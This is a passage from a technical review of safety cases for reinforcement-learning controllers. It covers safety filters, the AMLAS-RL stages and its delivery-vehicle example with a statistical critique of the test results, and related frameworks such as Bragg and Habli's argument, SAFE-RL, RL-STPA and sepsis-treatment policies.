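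A filter protects only against the hazards its designers encoded. Zhang and colleagues do not count falling as unsafe, because their requirement concerns only the protected region. Their 99.95% figure therefore does not cover a robot that falls on somebody outside that region.

For the delivery vehicle, a braking filter addresses SR3, the collision limit, but not the other two requirements. Stopping the vehicle inside an unsafe zone uses up the 20 steps that SR2 allows, and a vehicle that keeps stopping may run out of energy and fail SR1. With a filter, the policy no longer has the complete control that Imrie and colleagues gave it. Engineers have to divide the requirements between the policy and the filter, and the policy must still meet at least SR1.

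The collision rate also depends on how often the policy needs correcting. Suppose the filter fails once in every 10,000 times that it has to act, independently each time. A policy that needs one correction per mission would then cause a collision about once in 10,000 missions, and a policy that needs 50 would cause one in about 200. A fleet that runs 100 missions a day would have a collision about every 100 days with the first policy and every two days with the second. Retraining the policy can change how often it needs correcting, and therefore the collision rate, even if the filter stays the same.

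Frequent corrections also mean that the backup controller is choosing many of the actions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a policy for a simulated pendulum whose safety layer intervened on 80.6% of steps. A good success rate for such a system is mainly evidence about the backup controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car's policy heavily in early training, but the car strayed so far from its path that episodes ended early. The corrections became rarer as the policy improved.

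### Training with the filter switched on

Developers can add the filter after training or train the policy with it. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the machine may oscillate as the filter overrides them. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated car that earns reward by circling quickly within boundaries, using a filter in the tests of both policies. The policy trained with the filter had an average return of 19.2 and was safe in every test run. The policy trained without it had an average return of 9.0 and was safe in 98.4% of runs.

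*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that training under a filter need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach. The proof assumes that every episode starts in a safe state and that the developers keep using the same filter. It also assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could make a failure unavoidable and no others. In the experiments, a filter that simulated its fallback manoeuvre before allowing each action had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A filter that relied on a learned safety estimate had some violations, but fewer than training methods without a filter.

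*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) extends the theory to two competing robots. In its touchdown game, a four-legged robot lost the match if it fell, caused a collision or stepped out of bounds. Policies that used the same filter in training and in play had the highest win rates in simulation against eight other safe-RL methods. The theorem covers only opponents who also restrict themselves to safe actions, which a passer-by may not do.

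A policy trained this way may come to rely on the filter. Suppose it commands full speed towards an obstacle, the filter brakes, and the training program credits the good result to the policy's command. Training then does nothing to discourage that command. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies to study such effects, and Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a simple navigation task. The table shows how often the policies succeeded in tests.

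| Task and training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation, filter and reward penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Navigation, reward penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Navigation, neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| 2D spacecraft docking, filter only | 92% | 34% |
| 2D spacecraft docking, filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
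| 3D spacecraft docking, filter only | 50% | 44% |
| 3D spacecraft docking, filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |

The navigation policy trained with only the filter performed worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. Penalizing the policy for needing correction removed most of this dependence in the navigation task, but only some of it in 2D docking. The docking figures are averages over ten training runs, and Hamilton and colleagues found that whether a policy became dependent varied with the random seed. One successful run therefore does not show that a training method prevents dependence.

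Yang and colleagues want policies that are safe without a filter, and their humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without one. Wu and colleagues instead keep the filter on permanently, so relying on it does no harm while it works. Their approach has a drawback for a safety case, because one fault can remove all the protection at once. If the filter in the navigation task stopped working, the policy trained with only the filter would fail on 61% of runs, compared with 7% for the policy also trained with the penalty.

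Hamilton and colleagues found that policies trained with a penalty for breaking safety limits and no filter were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. Developers can therefore train a policy in a simulator to be as safe as possible without the filter, continue training with the filter so that the two work together, and test the result with the filter on and off. A safety case that treats the policy and the filter as two layers of protection needs both test results and the number of times the filter corrects the policy per mission. Developers should not multiply the two failure rates unless they can show that the policy and the filter fail independently, which is unlikely if they share a sensor.

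## How does AMLAS-RL adapt the six AMLAS stages, and what did its example show?

Reward checks, test missions and safety filters help a safety case only if developers know which claim each one supports and when they must produce it. AMLAS-RL, which Imrie and colleagues published in July 2025, sets this out for learned controllers. It keeps the six AMLAS stages but changes what developers produce at most of them.

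| Stage | What developers produce | Difference from AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the controller | None |
| 2. Requirements | RL safety requirements | They describe whole runs and may equal the system's requirements |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements with a justification, a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan | The plans replace three data sets |
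| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The log also records the reward function and any cost function |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and a log | The team follows the verification plan and looks beyond the reward |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log covers sequences of states |

Each stage should also end with a written argument, which developers make by filling in a GSN pattern with their evidence. Imrie and colleagues do not include a completed argument for their delivery vehicle or any revised patterns, so developers have to word the claims themselves.

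### Scoping and requirements

Stage 1 is the same as in AMLAS. The developers describe the whole system, its surroundings and the controller's role, then decide which safety requirements fall to the controller. The wording of these requirements must not depend on the technology, so they would also apply to a controller written by hand. For the delivery vehicle, SR1 to SR3 require it to arrive with energy left on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide on at most 10% of missions.

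Stage 2 turns these into requirements on the policy. In the example, the policy controls everything the vehicle does, so the requirements carried over unchanged. AMLAS-RL adds an early check for conflicts to this stage. Developers consider how they would express each requirement in a reward function and note which ones conflict with the task. SR2 and SR3 do, because the shortest path may run through an unsafe zone or close to the obstacle, while SR1 requires the same behaviour as the task. Reward designers then know in advance where they need a penalty or a separate cost.

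Copying the requirements unchanged left out robustness. Hawkins and colleagues say every model must have both performance and robustness requirements, where robustness means that the model still works when its inputs differ somewhat from those in training. SR1 to SR3 concern only performance, so none requires the vehicle to cope with a failed sensor or a worn wheel, and the verification team tested neither.

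AMLAS also asks developers to validate the requirements, either by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. A vehicle that only just met SR1 and SR3 would run out of energy on 30 of every 100 missions, sometimes inside an unsafe zone with the goods still on board. A reviewer who saw this in simulation would probably ask for a requirement on where a vehicle may come to rest.

### Plans instead of data sets

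In stage 3 of AMLAS, developers collect three sets of data, for development, internal testing and verification. A reinforcement-learning controller's data do not exist until a policy starts acting, so Imrie and colleagues ask for three plans instead.

The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how episodes start and end, how the controller perceives states and carries out actions, and how the team will track progress. The team let each episode run for up to twice the vehicle's energy supply to give it more time to explore. It set the initial number of episodes at 500, based on earlier experience, and planned to record each episode's total reward, arrivals, collisions and time in unsafe zones.

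The same developers are responsible for the internal test plan, which consists of 1,000 random missions, each ending when the vehicle arrives, collides or runs out of energy. They compare the average results with the requirements.

An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers may not see it while they work. Its purpose is to find out whether and when the policy fails. For the vehicle it had three parts:

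- 500 random missions, scored in the same way as the internal tests;
- 250 missions that start 0.2–0.3 metres from the obstacle, where anything closer than 0.1 metres counts as a collision;
- 5,000 missions from which to estimate a Markov model, the abstract model that PRISM checks.

Hawkins and colleagues worry that, in supervised learning, developers who see a failing photograph will train the model to handle that photograph and not the wider class of failures it belongs to. Keeping verification material secret guards against this. Random missions don't need this protection, because developers can know that objects appear at random without knowing where they will appear next. In the vehicle's plan, the start beside the obstacle is the part that benefits from secrecy.

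The verification scenario stays secret from the developers only until the vehicle first fails in it. After the vehicle did badly in these missions, Imrie and colleagues advised returning to stage 3 and reconsidering all three plans. Developers who do this will already know what went wrong. If they add similar starts to the training, another 250 such missions will show whether they have fixed that case. To look for other weaknesses, the verification team needs a scenario the developers haven't heard of, such as a destination directly behind the obstacle.

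### Four data properties, reread for a simulator

Hawkins and colleagues judge data by relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. AMLAS-RL applies all four criteria to whatever generates the controller's states, usually a simulator. Imrie and colleagues print the three plans without the data requirements the plans should meet, so the requirements in the last column of this table are invented, for a physical version of the delivery vehicle.

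| Property | Supervised learning | Simulator for RL | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The samples match the operating domain, for example by coming from the same camera model | The simulated inputs mirror those of the deployed system | Simulated range readings have the same spacing, range and noise as the real sensors' |
| Accuracy | The labels are correct, for example because three experts checked each skin image | The simulator reproduces real dynamics | After ten steps at the same wheel speeds, the simulated and real vehicles are within 2 cm of each other |
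| Balance | The samples have a suitable distribution, for example about equal numbers from each month | The training plan encourages exploration and returns to states where appropriate | At least 5% of training steps take place within 0.3 m of the obstacle |
| Completeness | The samples cover the operating domain, for example by day and by night | The simulator covers the operating environment adequately | Training includes every floor surface in the delivery area |

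In AMLAS-RL, accuracy concerns the simulator's state transitions rather than data labels. A simulator is accurate if it gives the right next state for each state and action, including states that only a bad policy would reach, because the controller's policy is bad when training begins.

Balance changes the most. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a set of road-sign images should cover 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a program can count the images in each one before training starts. A training plan for reinforcement learning can only give the intended balance, because how often the vehicle comes near the obstacle depends on the policy.

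AMLAS has a step for checking the data, with a record of the results. The list of AMLAS-RL artefacts, which its creators shortened, includes no such record. In a safety case, the missing check might fit into the stage 3 argument like this:

```
Goal G1: Training and testing cover the delivery area sufficiently
 |
 +- Goal G2: The data requirements are sufficient
 |     Solution Sn1: justification report
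 |
 +- Goal G3: The simulator and the three plans can meet the requirements
 |     Solution Sn2: simulator validation, review of the plans
 |
 +- Goal G4: The states visited in training met the requirements
       Solution Sn3: analysis of the recorded states, after training
```

G4 needs evidence from stage 4, so the developers cannot finish the stage 3 argument on the first pass. The overlap between the reward function in stage 4 and the data properties in stage 3, which Imrie and colleagues leave for future work, complicates this further. Candidate policies trained on different rewards visit different states, so each needs its own evidence for G4. The candidate that scores best in the internal tests could have the worst coverage.

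A workable rule would be to settle G2 and G3 before training, then repeat G4 for every candidate for installation and after every change to the reward. This takes little extra work in a simulator, which can already record every state.

### Training the vehicle

For stage 4 the team used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an RL algorithm for continuous states and actions that trains two neural networks together. The critic estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$ from the rewards the vehicle has received. The actor outputs the wheel speeds and learns to choose those with the highest estimated value. After training, the actor is the policy.

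The evidence that training worked is weak. The team concluded that the vehicle had learned because the published curves show cumulative arrivals rising much faster than cumulative collisions. But cumulative totals can never fall, and a policy that stayed at the tested rates of about 60% arrivals and 8% collisions throughout training would produce the same pattern. The arrival rate in each block of 50 episodes would show whether the vehicle was still improving when training stopped.

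The reward is justified even less. The AMLAS pattern for this stage has claims about the type of model, its parameters and the development process, but none about a reward function, because supervised learning doesn't have one. Imrie and colleagues consider it paramount to record the reward in the development log, but recording it doesn't justify it. They give a reason for choosing DDPG but not for the size of the penalties. The claim that each hazard has a reward term, a constraint or another protection would fit at this stage.

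### What the tests showed

The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, calculated from the number of missions as $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$.

| Missions | Arrived with energy left (SR1: at least 60%) | Collided (SR3: at most 10%) | Average steps in unsafe zones (SR2: at most 20 on each mission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random, by the developers | 60.2% (57.2–63.2%) | 7.56% (5.9–9.2%) | 15.94 |
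| 500 random, by the verification team | 60.8% (56.5–65.1%) | 5.4% (3.4–7.4%) | 15.51 |
| 250 starting near the obstacle | 57.6% (51.5–63.7%) | 7.6% (4.3–10.9%) | 23.48 |
| Markov model from 5,000 missions | 60.4% | 5.8% | 17.52 |

Imrie and colleagues concluded from both random sets and the Markov model that the vehicle complied with its requirements. They interpreted the missions near the obstacle as failures of SR1 and SR2. Only some of these conclusions hold.

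SR3 has the best support. In both random sets, the collision rate is below 10% even at the top of the interval. However, 7.56% of 1,000 missions would be 75.6 collisions, so either the team ran a different number of missions or the percentage is wrong. For the 250 missions that started near the obstacle, the interval reaches about 11%, so they do not establish that the vehicle meets SR3 from there.

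The tests did not settle whether the policy meets SR1. A policy with a true arrival rate of 59%, which fails the requirement, would score at least 60% on 1,000 random missions about one time in four. The failure near the obstacle is equally uncertain, since a policy with a true rate of 63% could plausibly score 57.6% on 250 missions. The team passed the 60.8% result and failed the 57.6% result, but chance could easily produce a gap that size with these sample sizes.

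Improving the policy would be far more efficient than running more missions. If the true arrival rate is 60.4%, the developers would need more than 90,000 random missions for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it exceeds 60%. If a better policy raised the rate to 65%, they would need about 600.

The team reported the wrong statistic for SR2. An average of 15.94 steps over 1,000 missions could mean that every mission complied, or that 759 missions broke the limit with 21 steps each and 241 had none. The average for missions near the obstacle was above 20, so at least one of them must have breached SR2. Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, but the team did not carry one out for SR2 as worded. The team could easily fix this by having the simulator count the steps in each mission and report how many missions exceed 20.

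A large group of failures is also easy to miss in the published averages. Of the 1,000 missions in the internal test, about 322 ended with neither an arrival nor a collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Successful missions took an average of 89 of the 250 available steps, which suggests that many of the 322 were lost or stuck rather than slightly late. A tester could check this by replaying those missions with more energy.

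These missions also affect the unsafe-zone figures. Each test ends when the energy runs out, so the step count stops too. In reality, a vehicle that stopped inside an unsafe zone would leave its goods there until somebody fetched the vehicle.

When the vehicle started beside the obstacle, the collision rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, which could be chance, but the average time in unsafe zones rose by half. The vehicle may be swerving away from the obstacle and into an unsafe zone, but Imrie and colleagues give no explanation, so the developers would have to look for one in the recorded runs. Until they know the cause, they can't tell whether adding more of these starts to training would help.

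### What the Markov model adds

The printed formulas for the model swap two labels. The definition gives a mission the status $m = 2$ if the vehicle has collided and $m = 3$ if it has arrived. The properties for PRISM to check are

$$C1: \mathcal{P}[m=2] \ge 0.6, \qquad C2: \mathcal{P}[m=3] \le 0.1.$$

Read literally, these require the vehicle to collide on at least 60% of missions and arrive on at most 10%. In the explanation that follows, 2 means arrival, so the mistake is probably in the definition. The reported results make sense only if the labels are swapped.

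The property for unsafe zones is the expected time spent in them until $m = 2$, but PRISM normally returns infinity for such a total if some runs never reach the target. About 40% of the vehicle's missions never arrive, yet the reported answer is 17.52, so the team must have checked something else. Counting the sign error in the printed reward, this is the third place where a reviewer would have to consult the code to learn what the team did.

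The model's agreement with the tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each simplified state includes the remaining energy, which falls by exactly one unit per step, so the state gives away the step number. Let $n_t(x)$ be the number of the $N = 5{,}000$ missions in state $x$ at step $t$, and $n_t(x \to y)$ the number that then move to state $y$. The model's probability of being in $y$ at the next step is

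$$\sum_x \frac{n_t(x)}{N} \cdot \frac{n_t(x \to y)}{n_t(x)} = \frac{n_{t+1}(y)}{N},$$

which is the share of the recorded missions that were in $y$ at that step. The model's arrival rate is therefore the arrival rate of the missions used to build it. Unless the team grouped energy levels into bands, 60.4% means that 3,020 of the 5,000 missions arrived, and the program's calculation added no information about SR1. The 95% interval for that count is 59.0–61.8%, which still reaches below 60%.

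The model could have been useful for other starting states. For example, the team could have used it to calculate the arrival rate from states 0.2–0.3 metres from the obstacle and compared the result with the 57.6% in the separate missions. Agreement would have supported the simplification. There is reason to doubt the simplification because it omits the distance to the destination. The model treats a vehicle about to arrive the same as one on the far side of the area if both have the same energy and distances to the hazards.

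Imrie and colleagues also think that trying to build a formal model is useful even if the model turns out to be unusable, because it makes a team explore the problem and may reveal habits such as staying close to objects on a particular route. That is plausible, and in this example anyone trying to build one who asked what information it needed to predict an arrival would have noticed that the distance was missing.

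### Deployment, in theory

Stage 6 remained hypothetical because of the failures near the obstacle, but Imrie and colleagues describe what it would have involved. Operational scenarios would cover the whole delivery, including the tasks before and after the drive, and check whether the controller's uncertainty affects the goods. The vehicle would record its behaviour, particularly when it crashed or entered an unsafe zone. The developers could then search the log for the state and action just before a fault and add a safety filter to override that action.

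The action just before a fault may not be its cause. A vehicle can be on a collision course for many steps before the last moment at which it could turn away, so the log is more useful if it starts well before that moment. The team's advice that the log should cover sequences of states is consistent with this.

A filter added at stage 6 would also invalidate some of the earlier evidence, because every test before it used the policy alone. The policy met SR1 by 0.2 percentage points in the internal tests. If the filter turned one successful mission in 100 into a stranded one, the measured arrival rate would fall from 60.2% to about 59.6%, and the vehicle would no longer meet SR1. The developers would have to repeat stages 4 and 5 with the filter on, or plan for it from stage 1.

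### Deciding when a result is good enough

AMLAS-RL does not set a rule for passing a test. The vehicle's developers compared averages with limits, so whether a policy passes is largely down to chance when its true rate is near the limit. A stricter rule would pass a policy only if the whole confidence interval meets the requirement, fail it only if the whole interval falls outside the requirement, and otherwise call the result undecided. Under this rule, all the SR1 results are undecided, and SR3 passes on random missions but is undecided near the obstacle.

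The requirements must also specify which missions they cover. Suppose random placement starts the vehicle beside the obstacle on one mission in 100, roughly the rate for an area 4 metres square. Even if the vehicle failed on all of those missions, its overall arrival rate would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points, so the result near the obstacle would hardly matter if SR1 is an average over all missions. The verification team assumed that SR1 should hold from every part of the delivery area. If so, the requirement needs to state that, and the testing programme needs to be much larger.

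Reviewers should also ask when the developers chose each limit. The internal test result is only 0.2 points above a 60% threshold based on unspecified domain knowledge. Imrie and colleagues want requirements settled before training to avoid wasted effort, such as training a policy before finding that the requirements are inadequate. Settling them first could also guard against choosing a limit to match the result, if a dated record from stage 1 shows when the developers set it.

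### From a perfect simulator to a real robot

The vehicle's training plan states that the simulator can capture the vehicle and its environment perfectly. This is true by definition because the vehicle exists only in simulation, so the example cannot test the method's most original part, its reinterpretation of accuracy and relevance. Hawkins and colleagues are more cautious about simulators. They suggest that some may need a separate assurance process, similar to the one aviation uses to qualify software tools, and they ask developers to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that these do not matter for safety.

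Imrie and colleagues plan to give a physical robot the same task. They name the Husky as a candidate and the robotics simulator Gazebo for training. The Husky has four wheels and turns by skidding them sideways, so the same wheel speeds will turn it by different amounts on carpet and on wet concrete, and the accuracy requirement will need measurements from each surface.

Relevance will be harder. The simulated vehicle has separate range sensors for the destination, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. A real laser range-finder measures the distance to whatever it hits and cannot detect radiation, so the team would have to calculate most of the 48 readings from a map and an estimate of the robot's position. The simulator would then have to reproduce the errors in that estimate.

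The same group had already worked with a real robot arm. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a project on gloveboxes, the sealed boxes with built-in gloves in which nuclear workers handle radioactive material. The team built a mock-up with an industrial arm, a two-finger gripper, two 3D cameras and 3D-printed "fuel pellets", and a simulated copy of it in Gazebo. They also made a false glass wall to cause problems for the cameras.

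A hazard analysis produced requirements such as placing objects correctly and keeping the glovebox intact. It assumed that nobody would manually correct the arm, so the autonomous system must ensure safety on its own. The team then applied AMLAS to training and deployment and concluded that the simulator needs its own evidence, including evidence of its physics engine's accuracy and its similarity to the physical set-up. Imrie and Stefanakos report no success or failure rates for the arm. They write that deliberately testing systems until they fail is invaluable for building assurance arguments, and in June 2025 they promised to apply AMLAS more fully within months.

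Paterson and colleagues report applications of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, while AMLAS-RL has one published example, which stopped at stage 5. In August 2026, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page on AMLAS mentioned neither AMLAS-RL nor a physical demonstrator.

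## What other safety arguments for reinforcement learning have been proposed?

In AMLAS-RL, developers build the safety argument in stages, fitting their evidence into a ready-made pattern for each one. Seven years earlier, Bragg and Habli proposed a single high-level argument for a whole RL system. Other researchers have since proposed questions for developers to answer, a way to find a learned controller's hazards, and arguments based on a run-time monitor or filter.

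### An argument about reconfiguration

Bragg and Habli wrote for a system that keeps learning after release. In shortened form, their argument is this:

```
Goal G1: The RL system is acceptably safe
 |   Context: the meaning of "acceptably safe", the system,
 |            its environment and the people affected
 |
 Strategy S1: Argue over system reconfiguration
   |
   +- Goal G2: The system is in a safe configuration
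   +- Goal G3: The system can reconfigure safely
   +- Goal G4: The system can move safely into a fail-safe state
   +- Goal G5: The fail-safe state is safe
```

A configuration is the way the system currently behaves, including whatever it has learned. The strategy divides the system's life into normal operation, a change of behaviour, the move to a fail-safe state, and the time spent there. If the system is safe in all four phases, it is safe throughout.

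Suppose one of the delivery vehicle's wheels wears down and the vehicle starts drifting to the left. G2 is the claim that its present policy still meets SR1 to SR3. G3 is the claim that updating the policy to correct the drift adds no new hazardous behaviour, such as cutting through unsafe zones. G4 and G5 apply if no safe update is available. G4 is the claim that the vehicle can brake without hitting anything, and G5 is the claim that it is safe where it stops, which would be false if it stopped in an unsafe zone.

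G3 is the hardest claim to support, because it has to hold for every update. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of adding a hazardous behaviour, independently of the others. A vehicle that updated its policy every night would have a 97% chance of at least one such update in a year. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the developers would have to reduce the chance per update to about 1 in 7,000.

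The argument also needs a claim that the system changes mode in time, because a good fail-safe state doesn't help if the vehicle starts braking too late. Bragg and Habli discuss this timing in support of G3 and G4 but don't make it a separate goal. They recommend leading indicators, which are signs that a system is moving towards danger, over lagging ones such as accident counts. For the vehicle, a leading indicator might be a steady fall in its closest distance to the obstacle from one mission to the next.

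They also list seven challenge areas. Some of these matter less if the developers freeze the policy:

| Challenge area | Question | With a frozen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Societal acceptance | Whose values should the system embody? | Remains |
| Risk and benefit | Do the benefits outweigh the safety risks, and is that enough? | Remains, but tests before release can estimate the risk |
| Cost and reward | How can the system learn from bad outcomes without causing harm? | Applies only to training |
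| Monitoring and feedback | How does the system decide that it needs to reconfigure? | Becomes a question of when to stop |
| Learning constraints | Does safety require limits on how the system learns? | Applies only to training |
| Fail safe | How and when should the system fail safe? | Remains |
| Intelligent safety | How can the system update its own safety case and explain its choices? | Only the explanation remains |

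Freezing the policy removes G3. The remaining goals describe a safe policy with a safe fallback, which is close to the Simplex architecture. Bragg and Habli leave G2 undeveloped, and AMLAS-RL could supply the evidence for it, so the two proposals fit together well for a frozen controller.

Bragg and Habli turned to Safety-II, which emphasises coping with the unexpected, because they did not think anyone could settle G3 before release. The safety case then has to change along with the system. They build on the dynamic safety cases proposed earlier by Denney, Pai and Habli, in which software keeps recalculating the confidence in each claim during operation. Bragg and Habli also consider a learning system that produces its own safety argument and evidence, an idea they call "highly contentious". One objection is that a single fault could affect both the behaviour and the argument. For example,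 a vehicle whose range-finder misses glass doors would also record that it had kept a safe distance from them.

Bragg and Habli say that the evidence for their goals is outside the scope of their paper, and they did not try the argument on a real or simulated system. The argument is useful as an outline, but readers can't tell from it how hard the goals are to meet.

### Questions in place of claims

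Dearstyne and colleagues designed the Safety and Accountability Framework for Evaluating Reinforcement Learning (SAFE-RL) to limit confirmation bias, the tendency of people who write a claim to look for evidence that supports it. Like a GSN argument, it has goals and subgoals, but below them it has questions, called ASK nodes. Developers answer each question by selecting evidence from a prepared list or writing their own justification.

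The framework has three goals:

- *Real-world readiness and adaptability* covers the variety of training scenarios, whether the algorithm suits the environment, and how the system handles unexpected conditions.
- *Risk management* covers training methods that reduce risk, constraints against known risks, detection of danger at run time, and automatic overrides.
- *Human-centric alignment and control* covers a person's ability to take over, the information that person receives, and the records available after a failure.

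Ten subgoals divide these goals further, with 17 questions between them.

One member of the team drafted the framework. Two others, who work on RL for small drones, asked for more specific questions, which led to five additions. An outside RL expert then reviewed it. These two and the expert then answered the framework's questions for their own projects, which covered drones that avoid obstacles and keep apart, drone routes that save battery power, and the command of small ground vehicles. All three had helped shape the framework they were testing.

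Dearstyne and colleagues published the answers to two of the questions. One was about detecting states outside the training domain, and the developer of the battery-saving routes received a tick for it despite writing "I don't have a complete answer for this". The other was whether the system shows the human overseer which factors matter most for safety. Two developers received ticks for displays they described mostly in the future tense. The ground-vehicle expert, who replied that only the people training the vehicles oversaw them in service, received the only cross.

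These results suggest that a tick shows only that somebody answered the question, not that the answer is adequate. A question can reduce confirmation bias only if "no" and "I don't know" count against the system. SAFE-RL would need a rule for when an answer passes, and somebody other than the developer to apply it. Dearstyne and colleagues did not compare their questions with ordinary claims, so there is no evidence yet that the questions reduce bias.

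SAFE-RL's questions could also be more precise. A developer who had installed one of the detectors that Haider and colleagues tested could truthfully answer that the system has a detection mechanism, even though those detectors often failed to raise an alarm in time. It would be better to ask what share of dangerous situations triggers an alarm in time, and what tests support that figure. SAFE-RL is still a useful set of prompts for a reviewer, particularly on human control, which Imrie and colleagues' vehicle example does not include.

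### Hazard analysis when one network does everything

SAFE-RL requires developers to know their system's hazards already. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding them. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over a system instead of a chain of broken parts. An STPA analysis has five steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
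2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, identify the situations in which it would be unsafe to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these unsafe control actions might happen.
5. Write requirements that prevent them.

Step 2 is difficult for a learned controller because one neural network turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, so there are no separate modules to draw. RL-STPA, an adaptation by Senczyszyn and colleagues, therefore divides the mission into phases instead of dividing the controller. The developers train one policy for the whole mission and then test it separately on each phase. They choose the phases from the order of events, from expert knowledge, or by grouping states in which the network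 behaves similarly. The unsafe control actions then refer to a phase, such as "avoid the obstacle", rather than to individual motor commands.

To find out why these actions happen, the developers disturb the policy and examine the runs that fail. The proposed disturbances include sensor noise, blocked vision, slow motors, wind, fog and moving obstacles. Based on the results, the developers either limit where the controller may operate or change its training and reward, then repeat the analysis.

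Standard STPA may be enough when the learned controller is one part of a larger system. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts, two of them RL experts, applied it to an RL algorithm that doses insulin in an artificial pancreas. The algorithm was still at the research stage, and the analysis did not cover how people would use it.

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried RL-STPA on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, but published results only for obstacle avoidance. In these tests, the drone had to fly past a tree to reach a target on the other side. The last column of the table gives the lowest true success rate consistent with the results of 20 episodes at 95% confidence.

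| Wind | Successful episodes | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 86% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 78% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 35% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 22% |

With three trees and no wind, 90% of episodes succeeded.

The tests were useful because they exposed a weakness that an average over calm flights would have hidden. But Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy around obstacles of the same size in wind up to 4.5 m/s, although one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed and the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Even in still air, the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree. They had listed this as a hazard, so the policy broke one of their own safety constraints.

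The RL-STPA paper attributes most failures in the 9 m/s wind to corrections that were too weak or too strong. Its list of unsafe control actions includes corrections that are too weak but not ones that are too strong, so the analysis should have added an entry for the latter. RL-STPA is supposed to work this way, with tests revealing hazards that the analysts missed.

The April 2026 paper describes extra training in wind but omits the results for lack of space. In slides from September 2025 titled *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues reported that this training raised the success rate in wind from 55% to 95%. If each figure comes from 20 episodes, an improvement this large is unlikely to be chance. However, the extra training used the same wind levels as the tests, so the result does not show how the drone would cope with other conditions,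 such as sudden gusts. According to the slides, the drone also kept its minimum distance in still air, which contradicts the later paper.

Another weakness of RL-STPA is that each test of obstacle avoidance starts at a fixed distance from the tree. On a complete mission, the drone would arrive with whatever speed and heading the navigation phase had given it, and some of those states might be harder to recover from. Developers could record the drone's state at the start of each phase during complete missions and start the phase tests from those states.

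The other problem is the number of disturbances. There are seven: sensor noise, blocked vision, sensor delay, motor lag, motor noise, wind and fog. Testing every combination at five levels each, with 20 episodes per combination, would take about 1.6 million episodes. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose concentrating on the most important combinations, but their published tests change only the wind or the number of trees, not both. They acknowledge that such testing can miss rare cases and that a simulator may not reproduce every hazard.

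RL-STPA is part of the wider Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process, which has seven steps, from requirements to use. Developers repeat the process for each candidate algorithm. They define the reward, any cost function and the safety requirements in the same step, before training. In AMLAS-RL, developers define the reward two stages after the requirements.

### One hazard followed through to a test

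*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) shows more clearly how a hazard analysis can change a learned policy. It presents a safety case for an RL policy that recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, to a doctor who makes the final decision. One hazard the team identified was a sudden change between two consecutive vasopressor doses, which can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

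The team defined a sudden change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and calculated the share of 2,160 patients in a test set who would have had at least one. The share was 3% under the clinicians' recorded treatment and 35% under the original policy's recommendations. It fell to 8% after the team gave the policy an extra input, the latest change in dose, and changed the training formula to penalize large dose changes.

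The extra input is a useful precedent for the delivery vehicle, because the vehicle's sensor readings don't include its remaining energy or the number of steps it has spent in unsafe zones. A policy learns much less from a penalty if it cannot observe what the penalty depends on.

The result is less convincing as evidence. The requirement was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", but it set no numerical limit, and the team accepted a rate of 8%, nearly three times the clinicians' rate. They also measured the improvement on the same patients they had used to find the problem. Nobody treated patients with the recommended doses, so the test covers only states that the clinicians' decisions led to. The published safety case develops the argument for this hazard and leaves the five other vasopressor hazards for later.

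In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, another RL adviser for sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure, and penalised them in the reward. Clinicians had made such decisions at 2.2% of the recorded decision points, and the retrained policy recommended them at 1.9%. Both figures come from the training data, and the team set the size of the penalty by trial and error.

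*Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (McDermid and Jia, 2020) uses the dose hazard from the sepsis work to illustrate a broader proposal with three layers: safety engineering for the whole system, safety of the machine-learning model, and ordinary good practice for safety-critical software. The software layer includes coding standards and static analysis, which checks a program for faults such as division by zero without running it. Static analysis would not detect a collision penalty with the wrong sign. Developers can catch that mistake by calculating the reward for a few short runs by hand and comparing it with the program's output.

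### Resting the argument on a run-time component

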